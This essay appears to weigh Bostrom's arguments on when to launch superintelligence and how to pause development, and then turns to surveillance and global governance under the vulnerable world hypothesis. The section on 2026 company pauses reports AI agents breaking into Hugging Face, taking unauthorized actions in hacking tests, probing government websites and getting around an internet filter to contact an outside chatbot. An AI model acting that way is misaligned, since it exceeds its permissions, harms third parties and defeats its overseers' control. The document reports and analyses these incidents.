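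The best launch date also differs from person to person. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Without discounting, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. He infers that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore bring the date forward.

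### Reaching the harbour quickly

Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that people should move quickly until somebody can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects the most useful safety research to happen just after a system exists, because researchers can then test it instead of guessing what it will be like, and can use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow after the easiest problems are solved.

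In one of his scenarios, a dangerous system is available from the start. Research reduces the risk by 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent a year for the next 12 months, 5 per cent a year for the next five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, it falls to about 14 per cent after 3.6 months and 10.5 per cent after 1.3 years. The risk then falls too slowly to justify the deaths that occur during the wait, so the best pause is 1.3 years.

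In another scenario, the system would normally take ten years to arrive, and safety research during that time would remove 5 per cent of the risk a year. If the risk started at 20 per cent and people could choose when the system arrived, they should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. They would give up ten years of slow safety research but would launch the system 8.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

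This advice assumes that rushing to build the system doesn't make it more dangerous. If hurried developers make choices that are hard to reverse, as Collingridge warned about technology in general, the risk would be higher when the pause began. The advice also assumes that somebody can hold back a finished system for a year. Competition will probably make development fast anyway, but rivals who cut corners to stay ahead, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, make the pause much harder. Bostrom himself notes that it is unclear who leads in AI and that the leader is at most a few months ahead.

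The best length for a pause also depends on how the world changes during it. A nearly superintelligent system might raise the death rate by helping people make biological weapons or start a war. If the death rate doubled once the system existed, the best pause in the first scenario would shrink from 1.3 years to about six and a half months. Good anti-ageing treatments would lengthen the best pause, because people could wait decades for a safer launch and still expect to be alive for it.

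Bostrom also models safety tests, which let people decide when to launch as they learn more instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, tests delay the average launch by a year and a half and reduce the average risk from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, good results let people launch two years sooner at a slightly higher average risk. Testing is useful only if the people in charge would act on a bad result.

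### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a badly designed pause could be worse than none. People who pause too early may decide it was pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help. Work may move to less careful countries or to secret projects. If governments exempt national security, they push AI from companies into the military, with less public oversight. Enforcement might require a control system that outlives its purpose. Unused computing power could build up and produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits.

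How likely each failure is depends on who imposes the pause:

| Who pauses | Main advantages | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company, by using up its lead | Needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up | May last only weeks in a close race |
| One government | Can last longer | Bureaucracy, military exemptions, and work moving abroad |
| Many governments by treaty | Can close military loopholes if inspectors can check compliance | Cheating, global control, and a ban that never ends |

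Bostrom finds the first kind relatively attractive. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

He lists possibilities without giving their probabilities, and some of them call for opposite remedies. The danger that a pause ends too soon is a reason to make it hard to lift, while the danger of a permanent ban is a reason to make it expire automatically. The list is therefore more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one. He also mentions that a failed campaign for a pause could still do some good, for example by getting governments to spend more on safety research.

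### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and mostly how well their lives go rather than what they want. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also calls the narrow focus on existing people a kind of deniability clause that lets Bostrom publish a reckless recommendation without defending it.

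Häggström gives no survey evidence for his guess, but the demand for consent doesn't depend on it. Even an operation that would lengthen a patient's life needs the patient's permission. When another critic raised a similar point in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that people can study the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't address who has agreed to the risk of following his practical advice to move quickly.

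Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets *p* stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the formula, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is then equal to certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, but the first is arguably worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children and carry on what people value.

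Bostrom replies that meeting the simple condition shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that the risk would be acceptable, and that his later models include more of the relevant factors. He also thinks that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

The first reply avoids the 97 per cent figure, but the problem remains at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes 5 per cent of it a year, the best time to launch under his timing model without discounting is still when the risk is 32 per cent, which raises the same question about killing 32 per cent of people. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is also doubtful here, because launching a dangerous system is an act. Jones also treats the two kinds of risk as equal, but he admits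 that many people feel they are different and that this could justify more caution.

Future generations change the answer more than any other assumption. Suppose that all that matters is whether humanity survives. Deaths from ordinary causes then drop out of the calculation, because other people will be born. The only cost of waiting is the hazard rate δ from other existential risks, and the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to:

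$$p^*=\frac{\delta}{\delta+k}$$

The table assumes that research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year:

| What counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people alive now | 2.5% chance of death | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Humanity's survival, if δ is 1% a year | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
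| Humanity's survival, if δ is 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

These views can be compatible. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, δ is 0.1 per cent, and someone gives humanity's later future the same weight as the long lives of everyone now alive, the best wait is roughly 16 years instead of nine. Bostrom agrees that concern for future generations can justify very long delays, and cites his own 2003 work in support.

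In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic argued that, by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view overall, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people centuries from now. But the critic seems right that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

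Bostrom also points out that waiting exposes people to dangers short of extinction, such as a nuclear war from which humanity would eventually recover, and that these count heavily for people alive now. He adds that if people could first become safe from both ageing and such disasters, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach. The case for speed therefore rests mainly on how dangerous life already is, and progress in ordinary medicine would weaken that case.

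### Appeals for a slower pace in 2026

Any plan to pause before deployment depends on whether the people building AI can stop. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 by September.

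The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They also argued that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026).

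The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* both stress. Their request for the ability to pace development fits Bostrom's advice fairly well, because a short pause late in development is possible only if somebody has already worked out how to agree on it and check it. The request also avoids the hardest questions, such as how dangerous a system must be before everyone stops and who decides when to restart.

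In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far too slow for AI. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators can help people decide when to pause, but they don't slow a company down by themselves. The other two steps would slow companies down, but no company can take them alone.

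### What the companies paused

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorized actions during hacking tests, and Fortune reported that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated.

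The pauses differed in scope and length. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and had paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

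OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got around an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools such as web access. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

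Governments also caused delays. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model. So a government can hold up a system for weeks after it is finished, when Bostrom thinks a pause would help most.

These episodes are good evidence that a leading company can stop valuable work for a few weeks without losing its position, even in a close race, but much weaker evidence that companies could keep to a year-long pause. Each company acted after an accident, chose its own terms and paused only part of its work. Each also had selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other firms may face lawsuits and new regulation. According to Fortune, both were reportedly working on more powerful models in early September. Axios describes the larger problem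 as a prisoner's dilemma, in which many developers might welcome a slowdown but each would lose too much by slowing down alone.

It is much harder to tell whether the pauses made anyone safer, because nobody can compare what happened with a world in which the companies had not paused. OpenAI's agent got around the internet filter less than a month after the company restarted its largest run, so the first pause hadn't fixed every weakness, though the problem might have been worse without it.

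Even if a pause reduced catastrophic risk, it would probably be too short for the reduction to be detectable. If research cut risk by 70 per cent a year, the fastest rate in Bostrom's scenarios, a two-week pause would lower a 20 per cent risk only to about 19.1 per cent. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how often their agents escape restrictions in the same tests before and after a pause, though it would still be unclear how closely such escapes are related to catastrophic risk.

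## Surveillance, policing and world governance as protection

The companies that paused AI training in 2026 did so voluntarily, and nobody could have forced an unwilling rival to join them. Voluntary restraint is not enough when a single person or state could devastate civilization, so Bostrom looked for protection that would work even if some people refused to cooperate.

### Four routes and an argument by elimination

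Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer contains a large population with the usual human range of them.
3. Create extremely effective preventive policing, which can stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act.
4. Create effective global governance, which can make states cooperate even when their vital security interests are at stake.

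In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom considers four ways to protect civilization from dangerous technologies: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of people's motives, strengthening preventive policing, and strengthening global governance. Each of the last three would remove one feature of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He rejects the first as a general solution because halting all invention is unrealistic and protective technology may never catch up with some weapons.

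Changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 vulnerabilities, since a few remaining attackers could still cause a catastrophe. It is more promising for Type-2a, where only a handful of governments matter. Being able to strike first safely would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines people becoming more altruistic, so that they would give up as much as 2 per cent of their income to avoid causing harm, rather than only 1 per cent. This would prevent disaster only if the harmful action saved them between 1 and 2 per cent.

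Bostrom also considers more specific measures, but each has limits. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the discovery, and controls on materials don't help if the materials are already everywhere. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, and a careful developer can't stop a careless one. This leaves policing and global governance, which he thinks could together stabilize most vulnerabilities and make it safe to keep inventing.

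The argument by elimination shows that no other measure is a general solution by itself. It doesn't address combinations of partial measures, which might be enough for the dangers that actually appear. For example, three independent safeguards that each stop 80 per cent of attempts would together let through only 0.8 per cent. The true figure would be higher because real safeguards often share weaknesses.

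Bostrom also judges the first two routes by what people could realistically achieve, but the last two mostly by the effects those routes would have if they worked. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that he treats a government's ability to solve a problem as if it guaranteed a solution. Many governments, for example, still subsidize fossil fuels even though they have the power to stop.

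### Which remedy suits which danger

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, easy mass destruction | The main remedy, because police can stop a person before an attack | Makes reluctant states police their own people |
| Type-2a, safe first strike | Little direct help, and possibly harmful | The main remedy, because an authority can forbid every state to use the weapon |
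| Type-2b, many small harms | Often unnecessary, because governments can penalize polluters afterwards | Makes every state do its share |
| Type-0, unforeseen accidents | Helps only after somebody recognizes the danger | Can enforce caution everywhere, but only if the authority recognizes the danger |

Some Type-1 dangers need both preventive policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate safeguards would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country is otherwise well governed and refused the safeguards because it values privacy.

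Domestic surveillance could make war between states more likely or more destructive. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. A government that could watch everyone could also suppress opposition to a war more easily. Better monitoring might instead help inspectors verify a disarmament treaty, but he thinks the harmful effect is at least as plausible if states have no reliable way to settle disputes.

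This is a practical problem because states are improving their surveillance much faster than they are building global governance, so the world could be better protected against Type-1 dangers than Type-2a dangers for a long time.

Global governance could remove the danger of a first strike by dismantling every nuclear weapon and sending inspectors to make sure nobody built new ones, but it would be hard to establish. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. A state that expects a rival to dominate a new authority might even go to war to prevent its creation.

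### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, or send a drone or the police.

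People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation requires them. Both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how people could misuse such a system.

He writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. The $140 is a condition and not an estimate of what the tags would cost. Whether the percentage is right depends on how one measures output:

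| | 2019, when the paper appeared | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 7.8 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Total cost at $140 each | $1.09 trillion | $1.16 trillion |
| Share of world output at market exchange rates | 1.2% | Just under 1% |
| Share at purchasing power parity | 0.8% | 0.5% |

These shares assume world output of about $88 trillion in 2019 and a little over $120 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, the figures are about $138 trillion and $215 trillion. Bostrom's claim was therefore slightly wrong at market rates when he made it, but correct at purchasing power parity. It is now correct on both measures, but only because prices have risen. Adjusted for inflation, $140 in 2019 is about $180 today, and at that price the total cost would again be about 1.2 per cent of world output at market rates.

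Market exchange rates give a better estimate of the cost of cameras and computer chips, which sell at similar prices everywhere, while purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local staff. By either measure, the total is less than half of world military spending. But output per person in the poorest countries is only a few hundred dollars a year, so richer countries would have to pay for the tags there. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

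### False alarms and missed attackers

Accuracy is a harder problem than money, because the people the system is looking for are so rare. Suppose that one person in a million starts preparing a mass attack in a given year, which is 8,300 people worldwide. If the system catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, the chance that a flagged person is an attacker is:

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

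Here π is the share of people who are attackers. If *d* is 99 per cent and *f* is 0.1 per cent, the system flags about 8,200 attackers and 8.3 million innocent people. A flagged person has about a one-in-1,000 chance of being an attacker.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged each year | Number worldwide | Innocent people flagged per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 million | 10,100 |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | 1,010 |
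| 0.01% | 830,000 | 101 |
| 0.001% | 83,000 | 10 |

Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. To achieve that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000 each year. At that rate, governments would imprison about 830,000 innocent people a year, compared with the roughly 11 million people now in prison worldwide.

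A second check would reduce the number of false alarms. In one version of the system, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous recording, and the authorities see it only if at least ten are worried. If each citizen has an independent 5 per cent chance of seeing a threat that isn't there, about 2.8 per cent of the 8.3 million false alarms would still reach the authorities, which is about 234,000, or 28 for each attacker. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because people watching the same misleading recording would tend to make the same mistake.

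The 83 attackers the system misses are a more serious problem. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one succeeds that year. A single success could kill billions, and the system would have to catch 99.99 per cent of attackers to bring the yearly chance below 1 per cent. Surveillance might also discourage some people from trying, which would lower these figures.

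The error rates of surveillance software would depend heavily on the weapon. Software might be trained to recognize someone growing a dangerous virus, but in the easy nukes scenario it would have to distinguish a bomb-maker from anyone else handling glass, metal and a battery.

### A reason in favour, with no overall verdict

Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh, to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether these changes would be desirable overall. He says little about their drawbacks because he considers them well known, and warns readers not to infer that the drawbacks are weak. According to Futurism's *Big Brother*, he told a TED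 audience that mass surveillance and global governance carried "massive risks".

The vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason only for policing that can stop acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and for institutions that can settle disputes that might otherwise devastate civilization. It doesn't support monitoring political opponents or giving a world government control over ordinary policy. But Bostrom also accepts that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single dominant superpower could settle such disputes by imposing its will in an emergency, which many people who would accept a narrow treaty would reject.

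Critics sometimes attribute a stronger view to Bostrom. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his statement that it would be unacceptable for even one state to fail to monitor its citizens continuously, and presents it as his response to black balls in general. Bostrom was discussing a biological weapon with which one person could kill billions, and he allows for other, equally effective safeguards.

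### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom suggests that governments could develop the system in advance but use far less than its full capacity. Someone who accepts the case for the system might still prefer to wait until a particular danger appears, but there might then be too little time to build it.

Bostrom warns that building a surveillance system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a government that wanted total control would only have to switch the system on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when less scrupulous people came to power.

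The danger that someone seizes the system is a state risk, so it accumulates for as long as the system exists. If the yearly chance is 0.5 per cent, the cumulative chance is about 22 per cent over 50 years and 39 per cent over a century. Building the system early therefore adds a large risk if the black ball arrives late or never.

Bostrom answers that a system designed in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny, because it could remove the need to build a worse system hurriedly in a crisis. Suppose the calmly designed system has a 10 per cent chance of ending in tyranny and the hurried one 40 per cent. Building early then lowers the risk only if the chance of a crisis that would produce the hurried system is above 25 per cent. His reply is reasonable for someone who expects such a crisis, but it can't reassure someone who doubts that a black ball exists.

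### Tyranny without an outside

A permanent worldwide tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, since Ord's definition of the term includes a complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies this definition to lasting repressive regimes that rely on AI surveillance.

Past dictatorships needed many people to watch everyone else. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or roughly one employee or informant for every 60 people. These workers and informants could tire of the work, leak secrets or refuse orders. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. If so, AI might make the Panopticon affordable, but it would also weaken one of the main limits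 on tyranny.

A world government would also remove the limit of outside pressure. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in less than four years, and their rule ended when Vietnam invaded. Nobody could invade to overthrow a world government, and its citizens would have nowhere to flee. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and says that if a pernicious ideology captured such a government, political progress might end for good.

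*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that capture is likely because every ambitious group would want to control an institution with so much power. Even a government that stayed loyal to its purpose would have reasons to suppress dissent and inventions that might weaken its position. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's own examples include AI that watches everyone and, possibly, a nuclear arsenal to deter rebels.

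The essay's historical evidence is weaker than its argument about incentives. It lists massacres and famines that governments were responsible for, but these happened in a world of separate states, and many occurred during wars that a world government might have prevented. These cases show that governments can kill on an enormous scale, but not that uniting them would lead to more deaths.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a black ball devastates civilization this century, and that a world surveillance system would cut that chance to 5 per cent. If the system also raised the chance of permanent tyranny by more than five percentage points, it would do more harm than good, even if tyranny were no worse than devastation. Tyranny could well be worse, because a civilization that lost 15 per cent of its people might recover. Bostrom says that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be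 worth accepting, which is true if the extra risk is small enough, but he doesn't estimate it.

### Losing the ability to correct mistakes

A single authority would also make its mistakes everywhere at once. When one country bans a useful technology, researchers elsewhere can keep working on it and show that the ban was wrong. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* raises the concern that a world government's mistakes would last longer, because nobody would be outside its jurisdiction to develop the technology that might correct them.

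The essay favours open societies that explore many technologies at once. It assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote, so making more inventions at a time makes it more likely that both arrive together. This argument is weaker than the one for correcting errors. The effect is small unless people make a large share of the remaining inventions at once. Suppose 100 inventions remain, including one danger and its antidote. The danger arrives before the antidote half the time if people make the inventions one at a time in random order, and about 45 per cent of the time if they make ten at a time. People also have to produce and distribute the antidote once it is invented.

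In the peer-reviewed reply *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that repression could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual, so reducing totalitarianism should be part of any protective policy.

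A novel can't establish how much repression increases the number of attackers. If surveillance caught 90 per cent of attackers, repression would have to multiply their number tenfold to cancel the benefit, and if it caught 99 per cent, a hundredfold. The objection is therefore strongest against a system that is oppressive but not very accurate, which is probably the kind governments would build first.

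Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify black balls and leave them in the urn. Such a map could direct research and regulation much more precisely than general surveillance could. But regulators might need a map so detailed that it would also help anyone who wanted to build the worst technologies.

### Whether safeguards could prevent abuse

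Bostrom's main proposed safeguard against the abuse of surveillance is *structured transparency*. The surveillance system would work only with permission from several independent parties, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. Encryption and automatic redaction would enforce these limits, so they wouldn't depend entirely on officials' good behaviour.

Suppose five parties each hold a key, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 95 per cent chance of responding in a real emergency:

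| Keys needed | Chance that corrupt parties can open the system | Chance that it works in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 77% |

Requiring three of the five keys gives most of the protection without making the system unreliable. But the calculation assumes that the key-holders are independent. If one political party could appoint all five, the chance of abuse would return to about 10 per cent. Encryption also can't stop a leader who controls the army from ordering engineers to rebuild the system without it.

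Nielsen calls Bostrom's solution extreme and suspects there are others, but he thinks the design of surveillance deserves more work. He proposes *provably beneficial surveillance*, which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. The guarantees would be mathematical where possible and otherwise rely on strong practical safeguards. Most existing systems have little outside oversight and give few tasks to independent bodies, so he thinks they could be much better.

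Nielsen is also surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency have done relatively little harm to individuals, given how much they know about people. Their record is only weak evidence that a world surveillance system could be safe. Courts, elections, journalists and competitors limit what these organizations can do, and a world authority might control or weaken all of these checks.

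### Narrower protection in biology

Bostrom's practical advice is much more modest than the Panopticon. He suggests starting with the fields where black balls seem most likely, by tracking important materials, checking customers and laboratory staff, and protecting whistleblowers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also accepts that a moderate increase in policing of risky technologies could be worthwhile. The two positions differ much less on these first steps than on world government.

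One such step is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who is buying it. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. But an attacker can look for the least careful supplier, so screening that covers 90 per cent of sales may provide much less than 90 per cent protection. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 had sent them.

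Screening also has to keep up with new designs. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

American rules from 2024 required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace those rules. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. Rules tied to federal funding don't cover privately funded buyers, and national rules don't apply to suppliers abroad. Owners of laboratory machines that print DNA can also avoid suppliers altogether, so Bostrom would prefer a few closely monitored companies to provide synthesis as a service.

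Laboratory oversight addresses Type-1 attacks and some Type-0 accidents. American institutions that handle listed pathogens must assess their staff, and federal agencies vet them too. These checks became more important after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist already trusted to work at an army biodefence laboratory.

Bostrom sees two gaps in this approach: people can move to countries with laxer rules, and the checks focus on samples of microbes even though information and technology are becoming the greater danger. The American policy of July 2026 goes further by ruling out some experiments, but it relies mainly on federal funding.

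### Nuclear weapons after New START

Nuclear arms control mostly addresses Type-2a vulnerabilities. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let inspectors verify compliance. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

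Even when New START worked, it left the United States and Russia able to devastate civilization. Its main benefit was to make each side's forces more predictable to the other, so neither had to assume the worst. It never covered China, whose arsenal is growing.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also helps against Type-1 vulnerabilities by keeping bomb materials under inspection. It depends on those materials being scarce, so it would be useless against easy nukes. A country can leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but unlike the authority Bostrom describes, it cannot compel every state to comply.

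### What governments have agreed on AI

According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It could reduce Type-0 accidents if auditors notice dangers that developers have missed. It does less to limit Type-2a races, because companies face no legal penalty for breaking the accord and other developers, including those abroad, haven't signed.

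The United States and China have begun to deal with part of the international problem. In May their presidents agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

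The channel addresses one route to a Type-2a disaster, in which a government mistakes an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company on its own, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. The government receiving an explanation would also have to believe it, even though a real attacker could offer the same one.

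In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he had earlier suggested later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The two governments' interests largely coincide on the spread of these capabilities, a Type-1 danger, so they may agree on it more easily than on their own competition.

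That competition continues. On 16 November, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Three days later, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting that left disputes over chips unresolved.

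The two countries have agreed to talk, but not to limit what either may build or to let inspectors check. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar step in 1963, when they set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It gave their leaders a faster way to clear up misunderstandings. But the first treaty limiting their long-range missiles came nine years later, after both had built thousands more warheads.
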